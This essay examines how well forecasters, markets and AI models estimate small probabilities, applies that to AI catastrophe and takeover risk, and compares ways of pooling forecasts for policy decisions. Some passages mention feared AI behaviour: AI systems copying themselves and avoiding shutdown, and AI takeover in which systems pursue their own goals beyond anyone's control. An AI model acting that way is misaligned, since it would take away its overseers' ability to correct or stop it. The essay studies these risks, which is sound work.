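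Real questions can expose errors at this scale. The Stochastic Parrot's *Polymarket's longshots are underpriced, not overpriced* (2026), an automated analysis of a site where people bet on future events, examined 1,024 questions that traders priced below 10% a week before they closed. The average price implied a 1.12% chance, or 11 or 12 events, but about 25 happened (2.44%, with a 95% range of 1.66% to 3.58%). The range would be too narrow if many of the questions depended on the same news, and the gap faded with prices from 30 days before closing. But a user with a cost–loss ratio of 2% who trusted the week-before prices would, on average, have been wrong to leave these risks uncovered.

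### Rare disasters in simulated cities

Researchers can rerun a simulation many times from the same moment to estimate the true probability of an event. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) used this method to test 24 AI models on rare events. They ran 15 cities in an open-source version of the game SimCity, with disasters switched on and nobody playing, and paused each city twice. The models read a report on the city and forecast what would happen over the next three to ten game years. The researchers then replayed each city 1,000 times from each pause and treated the share of replays in which an event occurred as its true probability.

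On 940 questions with true probabilities of up to 5%, the true probability averaged 1.5%, while the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. None scored better than a constant forecast of 5%, although that forecast has the advantage of being based on how the researchers chose the questions. More capable models overstated the risks less.

Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would show some of this overstatement. Suppose one city in ten burns down, and a forecaster who can't tell the cities apart says 10% for each. Those forecasts are calibrated, but a researcher who looks only at the safest cities will find the forecasts far too high. Lee and colleagues chose their questions by true probability, and the models saw only a written report, not the full state of the game. An evaluator checking the models' calibration would have to group the questions by the probability the models stated.

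The evaluator must choose the questions before looking at the outcomes, whatever rule they use to choose them. Scoring only the disasters that happened would reward whoever gave the highest probabilities.

Even 1,000 replays are too few to estimate the smallest probabilities precisely. If an event never occurs in 1,000 replays, the rule of three implies only that its probability is probably below 0.3%. Lee and colleagues left another 826 questions out of the rare-event score, all ones where the event never occurred in the replays.

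In a second game, FreeCiv, in which civilisations compete, the models again overestimated rare events, giving them average probabilities of 13% to 34% when the true rate was 2%. Nine models scored better than a forecast of the base rate, but these were the models that gave low probabilities to everything, which worsened their scores on likelier events. Their result is therefore weak evidence that they could tell which events would happen.

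The models made the opposite error when Lee and colleagues asked how large a quantity would become. Outcomes should exceed a calibrated forecaster's 75th percentile at most a quarter of the time. They exceeded the models' 75th percentile 56% of the time in FreeCiv, at 150 turns ahead, and 82% of the time in old American measles data, at 20 weeks ahead. A question about AI catastrophe could concern either one unlikely event on a list or the far end of a range of possible damage, and these results suggest that the two forms lead to errors in opposite directions.

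### When a good record carries over

So overestimation of small risks can be detected if there are hundreds or thousands of similar questions, contrary to what Narayanan and Kapoor conclude. They argue more convincingly that a good record on one kind of question doesn't establish skill on a very different kind. If a forecaster with an excellent record on elections announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year, that record would give nobody a reason to believe it. They say the same of forecasts of human extinction from AI.

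Some evidence suggests that forecasting skill carries over between more ordinary classes of question. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reciprocal Scoring* that superforecasters, people chosen for their accuracy in past tournaments, were well calibrated on subjects from economic output to simulated societies. Lee and colleagues found that AI models' rankings in their games closely matched the models' rankings on two sets of real-world questions, but only weakly matched those on a third. General ability may explain much of the match, because the evidence for any further link was inconclusive once the researchers controlled for it.

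But Gopalan and Hu's warning that a good overall record can hide errors also applies to real forecasts. *The knowability of the future* examined about a million resolved questions from four forecasting platforms, on topics from business to geopolitics (Tabarrok, *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, 2026). It found that events given a probability of p% happened about p% of the time. But according to Avi Blizovsky's report for the Israeli science site Hayadan (2026), a finer analysis found that the platforms consistently overestimated the chances of events in military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated them in elections.

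A user who knew the error in forecasts about technology could correct for it, as Wilks did with seasonal forecasts. But the user would still have to decide whether to classify an AI catastrophe as a technology question, a war question or neither. The evidence on small probabilities is no easier to apply, because the AI models overestimated the chances of rare disasters in a game, while bettors on Polymarket underestimated the chances of long shots.

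Track records may not help to choose between forecasters who disagree about extinction risk. In a 2022 tournament on existential risk, participants' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their long-run risk estimates, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

The institute now also publishes forecasts from AI models. In *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), four leading models forecast a 0.01% chance of an AI catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity within 12 months, and a 0.47% chance by the end of 2030. The institute supports these figures partly by noting that an AI model had matched superforecasters on the institute's general forecasting test. That is a good reason to trust the model on questions like those in the test, but testing the 0.01% figure itself would require about 30,000 comparable cases without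 an event.

Evaluators can at least check whether such forecasts are consistent with each other. The two forecasts imply an average risk of about 0.14% a year from late 2027 to the end of 2030, roughly fourteen times the risk in the first 12 months. They are consistent if the danger is growing quickly, in which case the models should be able to explain the growth. Forecasts that pass this check can still be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

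### Asking for small numbers

How a researcher asks for a small probability can change the answer far more than any of these errors. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal describes two surveys by the Forecasting Research Institute. When the institute asked college graduates for a percentage, their median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. It then asked people from the same sample to complete the phrase "1 in X", after showing them examples such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning. The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

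The 2% is 600,000 times the later figure. The two answers would lead to opposite decisions on nearly any costly precaution, and we can't tell from the surveys which is closer to the truth. We also can't tell whether the format or the examples made the difference, because the second survey changed both. The institute suggests in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT* that the answers are unstable because people usually treat a tiny chance as zero, but give it too much weight once somebody asks them to think about it.

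Trained forecasters seem to do better, at least on familiar subjects. Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist who studied geopolitical forecasts, told the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum that precise numbers helped forecasters most when the probabilities were very small. Rounding their answers made them less accurate, so the forecasters had some ability to tell, for example, a 2% chance from a 5% chance. This evidence covers low percentages on geopolitical questions and doesn't show whether forecasters can judge one-in-a-million chances.

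Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that scoring rules also push forecasts up. A forecaster who finds 1% and one in a million equally plausible will get the best expected score by stating the average, about 0.5%. The average is still the right number to use in the cost–loss rule, because the expected loss depends on the average probability. Their complaint has more force when somebody treats the 0.5% as a measurement.

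### Scoring the steps before a catastrophe

One partial remedy is to ask about earlier events whose outcomes people can check. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about human-caused epidemics that kill 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

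Anyone with the test can check whether a model has that ability. The 1.5% is much harder to check, because it would take about 200 years without such an epidemic, all at the same level of AI ability, to count against it. Two people may also give some dangerous ability the same 50% chance of appearing, while one thinks it would lead to catastrophe one time in five and the other one time in five thousand. If the ability appears, both get the same score, which does nothing to settle their disagreement about the risk of catastrophe.

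The Forecasting Research Institute proposes that opponents agree in advance on short-range questions whose outcomes would change their minds. This stops them from explaining away an awkward result, but they still judge for themselves how much to change their minds. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes good stand-ins for long-run outcomes as elusive.

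### Forecasters who predict each other

Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters without waiting for an outcome. The organiser divides people with good forecasting records into two teams and pays each person according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median. If everyone expects the other team to work hard and reach the best available answer, each person's best strategy is to do the same.

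Karger and colleagues tested the incentive on 1,284 people, who forecast ten quantities about a month ahead, including Covid-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. The researchers told some of them that prizes would depend on accuracy, others that prizes would depend on matching a panel of superforecasters, and the rest that winners would be drawn at random. On the main measure, where lower is better, the median scores were −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the matching group and −0.34 for the random-draw group. The prize for matching the panel produced forecasts about as accurate as the accuracy prize on this measure, but slightly worse on a second measure that used people's full range of predictions.

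None of the ten questions concerned a rare event, and on all of them extra effort could bring people closer to the truth, as the theory requires. The paper's model assumes that each forecaster receives independent information that is correct on average. If forecasters instead share the same mistaken belief about AI, they will agree with one another and win their prizes. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the medians from past tournaments are now public, so a forecaster can score well by staying close to them.

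The prize proposed by Karger and colleagues has the same problem with small probabilities as the Brier score, because it is based on a forecast's squared distance from the other team's median. If that median is 0.4%, a forecaster who says 0.04% is penalised very little for the 0.36-percentage-point miss, even though the forecast is only a tenth of the median. An organiser could score the ratio between the two numbers instead, which would reward closer agreement but still not test whether either number was right.

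The method may be more useful for estimating how much a precaution would help. Ordinary tournaments can't score such estimates, because nobody sees what would have happened without the precaution. Karger and colleagues also had two teams of a dozen accurate forecasters estimate how 13 American policies or combinations of policies would affect Covid-19 deaths. The teams converged on recommendations that the researchers judged sound in hindsight. However, the teams had months of data on the disease, and forecasters would have much less evidence about an AI precaution.

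### Learning from smaller events and near misses

Smaller events of the same kind can help when we know how they relate to larger ones. As Narayanan and Kapoor explain, astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can use them to estimate the frequency of large ones that nobody has seen, because physics supports the extrapolation.

Without such a theory, even a large record is a poor guide. titotal describes a study of over 13,000 terrorist attacks in which the number of deaths followed a power law. Extending it to the whole human population gives a 3-in-a-billion chance of extinction from a terrorist attack in the next 50 years. But the data cover about three orders of magnitude, and the extrapolation adds seven more. The power law's exponent also varied between 1.5 and 3 over the period, and across seven orders of magnitude that difference alone changes the answer by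 a factor of about 30 billion. The record of deaths from AI is far smaller, and those deaths involve systems unlike the ones people fear.

AI developers have a better source of near misses in their own models. A model produces each possible answer with some probability, so a developer can measure how close it came to a harmful answer even when it gave a safe one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses the highest probabilities of a harmful answer in a small test to predict the highest among many more queries. In tests on instructions for making 19 dangerous substances, the method could predict especially risky queries in later use even when none of the 100 to 1,000 queries evaluated was especially risky. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) instead estimates the probability of a particular rare behaviour from the model's internal activity.

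Developers can check such estimates by running the model many more times, which makes them the most testable small probabilities in AI safety. The estimates apply only to behaviours that testers have thought to look for, and to queries like those in the test. To estimate the chance of a catastrophe from a 1-in-100,000 chance of a harmful answer, a forecaster still has to judge who would receive the answer, whether they could use it and whether anyone would stop them.

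## The track record of AI forecasts

The best-known estimates of the risk of extinction from AI come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute held from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats or existential risk in general. They read background material, argued in writing with their teammates over several months, and could win money for accurate forecasts and persuasive reasoning. These are the median probabilities they gave for human extinction caused by AI:

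| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' median forecast is eight times the superforecasters' for 2100 and 200 times theirs for 2030. The groups therefore disagree proportionally more about the years closest to decisions made now.

Disagreement within each group was larger still. Among the 88 superforecasters who answered, the highest estimate for 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero estimate. All but two of the 29 AI experts gave figures between about one in a thousand and near certainty, and the other two gave much lower ones. Another sample of superforecasters might well have a median close to 0.38%, but that would only show where the middle of the group is. Months of argument barely narrowed the range. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting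 Existential Risks”*, few participants changed their minds, even among the most active.

Neither group is a neutral sample. About 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about existential risk is common. A reader commenting on the announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, against 19% of the superforecasters, and suggested that the experts who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas. The tournament's report says that its experts do not represent their fields.

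Superforecasters may have the opposite bias. They earned the title on questions that mostly resolved within two years, and most things change little in that time. Someone who habitually expects little change would do well on such questions but could be badly wrong about a fast-changing technology.

### Four surprises about AI

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had known answers. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the institute compared these answers with the forecasts. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities they gave in 2022 to results that AI systems later achieved.

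| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four outcomes weren't independent, because the same improvements in language models produced all of them. If they had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about one in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' a chance of about one in 500. At the other extreme, the four could count as a single surprise, and an event given a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. The right interpretation is somewhere between these extremes. The superforecasters did clearly worse than the experts on AI, but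 four related questions are too few to establish how much worse they would do on future questions.

Both groups expected climate technology to improve faster than it did, so their errors weren't a general failure to expect change. The median superforecaster predicted that machines would be capturing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the median expert predicted 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

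Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat either of two mechanical rules that the Forecasting Research Institute tried, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

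The median forecasts did much better than the typical individual's. There is weak evidence that they beat the no-change rule, and none that they beat the trend. This matters because the XPT's famous risk estimates are also medians. Taking a median removes errors that differ from person to person, but not errors that most of the group shares, such as expecting AI to progress too slowly.

Extending past trends works for forecasting benchmark scores, but there is no past trend from which to forecast human extinction. A government concerned about extinction therefore can't replace the forecasters with this rule, even though it performed as well as they did.

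### Agreement that powerful AI is coming, with different fears

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an eight-week project that the institute ran in April and May 2023 to find out why forecasters disagree so much about the risk. The project had 11 "concerned" participants and 11 "sceptics". The concerned participants were experts whom the study's funder, Open Philanthropy, and people in effective altruism had recommended. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Because the researchers chose people who disagreed, the participants' forecasts don't represent what experts in general believe.

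After dozens of hours of reading, discussion and video calls, the concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%. The definition of existential catastrophe includes a permanent collapse of civilisation as well as extinction. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates cited an outside reason, that politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

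Both groups expected powerful AI. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. The groups disagreed about how long AI would take to get far beyond human abilities, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult, and how well society would respond. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The groups nearly agreed about the danger over the next thousand years. The concerned group gave a 40% chance of severe harm from AI, such as extinction or the loss of half the population, and the sceptics gave 30%.

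Participants also looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would bring the two sides closer. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. So most of the disagreement about 2100 would probably remain even after every forecast for 2030 had resolved.

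Some sceptics thought the disagreement mattered less than it seemed. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance that most of humanity dies. In terms of the cost–loss model, they thought both probabilities were above the break-even point.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Larger surveys avoid some of the XPT's selection problems but add others. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews the series of surveys that Katja Grace and colleagues send to people who have published at leading AI conferences. In the 2023 round, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. The median date for the full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116.

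These dates are hard to reconcile. A machine that is better and cheaper than people at every task could presumably do every job, yet respondents put 69 years between the two milestones. The time needed for adoption could explain some of the gap, but rewording a question about a single milestone can also move the answer by ten to fifteen years.

In the 2022 round, respondents estimated how good or bad the long-run effects of such machines would be, and the median respondent gave a 5% chance to "extremely bad" outcomes such as human extinction. This estimate is conditional on the machines existing and has no deadline, so it isn't comparable with the XPT's 3% by 2100. Respondents also had to divide 100% among several outcomes. Anyone who believed the risk was one in a million would have had to enter 0.0001% and adjust the other answers to fit, and many would rather have rounded to 0% or 1%.

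Most of the invited researchers didn't reply. Suppose that one in six replies and that half of those give a risk of at least 5%. The share of all invited researchers who would give at least 5% could then be anywhere from 8% to 92%, depending on what the others think. The plausible range is surely narrower, since people ignore surveys for many reasons unrelated to AI risk, but a large number of replies doesn't narrow it if the response rate is still this low.

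### A panel that answers repeatedly

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced the institute's newest project, LEAP, which regularly surveys the same group of 339 experts, about 60 superforecasters and some 1,400 members of the public. The institute began the survey in mid-2025 and published the first results that November. Most of the panel's early forecasts were for far less progress than the leaders of AI companies were predicting.

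Some of these forecasts can already be checked against events. In the summer of 2025, the panel forecast whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the experts' median forecast as 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of these problems, found with the company's model Claude. Two organisations behind the proof-checking language Lean and its library endorsed the proof the next day, as MoveTheNeedle.news reported in *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

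The figure for 2027 may have been low partly because of the prize rules. Many of the more doubtful panellists pointed out that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, waits at least two years after a proof is published. The institute is withholding the money until mathematicians understand the proof, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026). A panellist who expected a proof by 2027 but no prize could reasonably have given a very low number.

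LEAP's forecasts of software skills began to look too low even sooner. The evaluation group METR measures the length of the programming tasks that AI systems can complete 80% of the time, in hours of a human expert's work. When the panel began answering on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster 3.5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) records that on 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The experts' median date for eight-hour tasks was 2030, more than three years away, although reaching that length would take only a little over one further doubling and a single model had just doubled the record.

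Counting only such cases would be a mistake. A question about whether something will happen by 2030 can resolve early only as "yes", because nobody can mark it "no" until 2030. The questions about the mathematical olympiad and the Riemann hypothesis entered the record early because AI succeeded. Some forecasts that were too high may not have reached their deadlines yet. The three benchmark scores and the METR forecast are better evidence because they concern how high a number would be by a set date, though METR's result also entered the record before its deadline because it was high.

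The panellists have moved towards expecting faster progress. The institute asked them to rate how important AI will be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. Among people who answered both in mid-2025 and nine months later, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters now expect human-level AI slightly sooner than the experts do. They give it an 80% chance this century, with a median date of 2047 if it comes, or roughly a 40% chance by 2047. Superforecasters in the XPT had put the chance at about 20% by 2050, under a different definition.

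### What the panel expects to go wrong

In May and June 2026, LEAP turned to catastrophes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' median probabilities that AI will cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity within five years:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progresses slowly to 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
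| If AI progresses rapidly to 2030 | 1% | 5% | 10% |

AI is a capable assistant in the slow scenario and matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work in the rapid one. If the panel's estimate for moderate progress falls between its estimates for these two scenarios, the median expert's overall estimate for 2100 is between 2% and 10%.

Narrowing that range requires a probability for each scenario, but LEAP's best-known figure is a forecast of opinion. Its experts predicted that 23% of panellists would choose "rapid" as the best description of progress when 2030 came. The institute at first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030, and corrected the wording after readers objected.

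The table also doesn't show that slowing AI down would cut the risk to a fifth. Progress might turn out slow because the technology is harder than people think, and such a world could be safer for reasons that a law can't reproduce. Sarma and colleagues similarly complain that forecasts in general seldom show a decision-maker whether a course of action would change the probability. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), AI forecasters now match the best humans on ordinary questions but haven't yet been shown to do so on conditional ("if") questions.

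Forecasts of smaller disasters can be tested sooner. The median expert gives a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, and the median superforecaster gives 70%. Both groups think that if such an event happens, there is a one-in-four chance it will be by 2031. This implies a probability of about 16% to 18% by then, which is high enough to score alongside other forecasts. The superforecasters give the higher probability on this question, so they don't simply give low numbers to anything alarming.

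The Forecasting Research Institute's latest wave of forecasts, reported in *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, covers the benefits of AI, including a ten-year rise in life expectancy if progress is rapid. A government considering a delay would have to count postponing such gains as part of the cost.

### Warnings from inside the field

Some individual experts are far more worried than any panel. In his November 2026 Hinton Lectures in Toronto, Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI and had just joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes the definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursue goals of their own and have so much power that nobody can stop them. Christiano thinks a takeover would be reasonably likely to kill many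 people, but it needn't kill a tenth of humanity, so LEAP's figures don't directly contradict his forecast.

Christiano has also put the chance of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10%, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026). On current trends, Christiano sees a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year, according to Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026). If a takeover requires such a system, the two figures imply that such a system would take over about 30% of the time. Christiano puts the three-year risk near 50% if AI companies take no proactive steps, according to EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026).

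Short deadlines make these forecasts only slightly easier to test than the XPT's. Suppose a minister finds Christiano as credible as a sceptic who puts the annual risk at 0.1%. After a year without a takeover, the minister should still give Christiano's view a weight of 47%. Three such years would lower it to about a third, but only if the companies had done nothing to reduce the danger, because otherwise the 50% forecast would not have been tested.

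Other well-known warnings are similarly conditional or vary between occasions. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's. They also quote two estimates from the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who once suggested telling governments that there was a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years, and on another occasion put the existential threat at over 50%.

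These experts know the technology better than almost anyone, and Christiano's reasons are worth considering whatever probability he gives. But journalists and lecture organisers don't pick speakers at random, and an expert who thinks the risk is one in ten thousand is unlikely to give several lectures about it. The warnings that reach the public would therefore be alarming even if most experts were unworried.

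### From underestimated capabilities to underestimated danger

Forecasters, and superforecasters in particular, have expected too little of AI. Many people conclude that they must also have underestimated the danger.

The inference has some merit, because AI can cause most of the feared catastrophes only once it is powerful enough. The probability of such a catastrophe by some date is the chance that sufficiently powerful AI exists by then, multiplied by the chance of catastrophe if it does. Anyone who underestimates the chance that such AI exists will therefore underestimate the probability of catastrophe.

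The XPT's own forecasts can be used to put a rough limit on this correction. The superforecasters put human-level AI by 2050 at about 20% and extinction from AI by 2050 at 0.03%. If extinction requires human-level AI, being certain that it would arrive by 2050 would raise their extinction estimate fivefold, to 0.15% (0.03% / 0.20), still well below the experts' median of 1.1%. For 2100, the correction is very small if AI of that kind is enough for a catastrophe, because the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration were already 90% sure of powerful AI by then. Complete certainty would raise their risk estimate from 0.12% to 0.13%. The correction could be larger if a catastrophe requires AI far beyond human abilities, since the sceptics may have been much less sure of that.

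These sums treat the second factor as fixed, but it may not be. Optimists and pessimists on LEAP's panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk by leaving society less time to adapt. The sceptics' low estimates also rested partly on the assumption that the world changes slowly, and that assumption has done worst on AI questions since 2022. Sceptics who have been surprised by the speed of progress have some reason to doubt that centuries will pass between powerful AI and AI that runs the world.

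However, the XPT found no relationship between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-run risk. If forecasters who underestimated AI progress also underestimated its danger, the more accurate forecasters might have been more worried. But this is a weak test, since only a few of the 38 questions were about AI, and someone could score well by accurately forecasting unrelated things such as the price of hydrogen. Among participants from the general public, the more accurate ones gave lower estimates of risk. That may only be because careful people are less likely to give large round numbers when asked about extinction.

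The adversarial collaboration is stronger evidence against the inference. Both groups were about 90% sure that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100, yet their risk estimates differed by a factor of more than 150. Part of the gap came from disagreement about how soon AI would far exceed human abilities, and faster progress than expected is relevant to that question. But they also disagreed about what goals AI would have, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how society would respond, and benchmark results provide little evidence about those questions.

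AI has become far more capable than the superforecasters expected without causing a catastrophe. Critics can cite this as evidence that the risk is low, but the evidence is weak, because the people who are most worried didn't expect a catastrophe from systems as capable as those of 2025 either. It would be stronger if AI had already surpassed people at nearly everything.

### How much the error matters for a decision

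In the earlier break-even table, spending 1% of American GDP for ten years was justified if the risk exceeded 0.17% and the money removed half of it. The threshold rose to 1.7% if the money removed a twentieth of the risk and to 8.3% if it removed a hundredth. The table assumed a single danger at the end of the decade, so comparing these thresholds with the XPT's figures for 2100 requires assuming that the spending removes the same share of the risk over the whole century.

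With that proviso, the programme that removes half of the risk is worthwhile at both XPT medians (0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for experts), and the one that removes a hundredth is worthwhile at neither. The forecasters' record can change the decision only in the middle case, where the experts' figure is above the threshold and the superforecasters' is below it. That programme would be worthwhile if the superforecasters' figure were too low by a factor of about 4.5 or more.

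An error of that size is possible. LEAP's experts put the risk of catastrophe five times higher under rapid progress than under slow progress. A superforecaster who had assumed slow progress and accepted that ratio would raise their estimate from 0.38% to 1.9%, just past the threshold. But the ratio is an untested judgement. The resolved questions give good reason to think the superforecasters' number is too low, but they don't show whether it is too low by a tenth or by a factor of ten.

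## Choosing when the forecast's skill is unknown

A government must decide on precautions even when nobody knows how accurate the forecasters are. Suppose a precaution costs $15 billion and would prevent a loss of $1 trillion, so its break-even probability is 1.5%. The government has two estimates of the risk, 0.38% and 3% (the XPT medians for superforecasters and AI experts), and trusts them equally. If 0.38% is right, skipping the precaution costs $3.8 billion on average, which is less than its price, so buying it would be a waste. If 3% is right, skipping it costs $30 billion on average, twice its price.

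Different rules for making such a choice mostly agree when both estimates are on the same side of the break-even probability, but here the estimates are on opposite sides.

### Acting on the average

One rule is to average the estimates and make no further adjustment for doubt about which is right. If each estimate has a 50% chance of being right, the government's own probability is their mean, 1.69%, and the expected loss without the precaution is $16.9 billion. The expected loss would be the same if scientists had measured the risk at 1.69%, because it is proportional to the probability. The government therefore buys the precaution.

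Phillips-Robins's *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (2022) recommends that American regulators start from calculations of this kind, even for extreme and poorly understood risks, and add a written argument that makes sense without the numbers. People reason badly about probabilities, but the same biases affect their intuitions and rules of thumb, so Phillips-Robins thinks the remedy is better estimates.

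The main objection is that averaging guesses just produces another guess. Phillips-Robins quotes the philosopher Jon Elster, who says a political scientist could be made to give a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, and asks whether anyone would consider acting on it. The legal scholars Jacob Gersen and Adrian Vermeule say such numbers lack "any credible epistemic warrant".

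The result also depends on the weights. The precaution is worth taking if the experts' estimate deserves a weight of more than 43%. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor favour the superforecasters because past research found that trained generalists forecast better than specialists. But the specialists did better on the XPT's questions about AI progress. Weights of 40% and 50% are both easy to defend, and they lead to opposite decisions.

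### Two ways to average

Many forecasters combine estimates by taking the geometric mean of the odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. For the government's two estimates, the calculation is:

- 0.38% becomes odds of 0.0038, and 3% becomes odds of 0.0309.
- The square root of their product is 0.0109.
- Converting these odds back gives a probability of about 1.07%.

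This is below 1.5%, so the government doesn't buy the precaution. This method in effect gives the experts' estimate a weight of 27%, compared with 50% under the arithmetic mean.

One reason to use the geometric mean is that it handles new evidence consistently. If both forecasters learn something that doubles the odds, the geometric mean of their odds doubles too. With the arithmetic mean of their probabilities, the order matters: the government gets 3.32% if it averages first and then doubles the odds, but 3.29% if it averages after the forecasters have updated. *Support for Geometric Pooling* describes a related theorem about forecasters who start from the same beliefs. Except in trivial cases, an arithmetic average that gives each of them some weight can't match the conclusion of someone who updates on their opinions using the laws of probability.

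*Average probabilities, not log odds*, an online essay, defends the arithmetic mean, which is the correct method if one source is right and nobody knows which. The government described its own position that way. The essay also shows that the geometric mean of odds can produce probabilities that don't add up to 100%. Suppose that exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the others. The geometric mean of odds gives each event about 32.5%, for a total of about 97%. Rescaling makes the total 100%, but then the probability of an event depends on whether anyone asked about the other two.

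The geometric and arithmetic means differ most when one estimate is extremely low. If the superforecasters had said one in a billion, the geometric mean would be about one in 180,000. The arithmetic mean would still be 1.5%, because the average of two probabilities is at least half the larger one. With the arithmetic mean, the experts' 3% is therefore enough to justify the precaution at this break-even probability, however low the superforecasters' estimate is.

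Readers of the essay argued about whether this is a fault. In one reader's example, nine people give a lottery ticket one chance in 100 million and a tenth gives it one in ten. The arithmetic mean is about one in 100, which would make the ticket look like a bargain. Another reader replied with a case that has the same numbers. Nine people use the length of a particular genetic sequence to estimate the chance that someone will catch a virus containing it. The tenth has looked the sequence up and found it in every known variant of the Covid-19 virus. One can't tell from the numbers alone whether the tenth person is foolish, as in the first case, or the only informed one, as in the second.

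Some readers also reported that the geometric mean had been more accurate on real forecasting questions. That is a good reason to use it for ordinary questions, but the usual scores barely distinguish 0.38% from 3%. Another reader simulated experts who see the same evidence unfold but stop watching at different times, and the geometric mean did better because the more extreme forecasts tended to come from those who had watched longest. Participants in the XPT, however, shared their arguments for months and still disagreed, so an extreme forecast there is weaker evidence of extra knowledge. Their disagreement looks more like a choice between two views of the world, which favours the arithmetic mean, although both views could be wrong.

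### Keeping the whole range

The government could also choose without averaging the probabilities. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) studies forecasters who report a set of probabilities, such as "between 50% and 70%", because their evidence doesn't support a single number. The natural rule for such a forecast is to prefer an action only if its expected result is better under every probability in the set. This rule doesn't settle whether the government should buy the precaution, because buying is better at 3% and worse at 0.38%.

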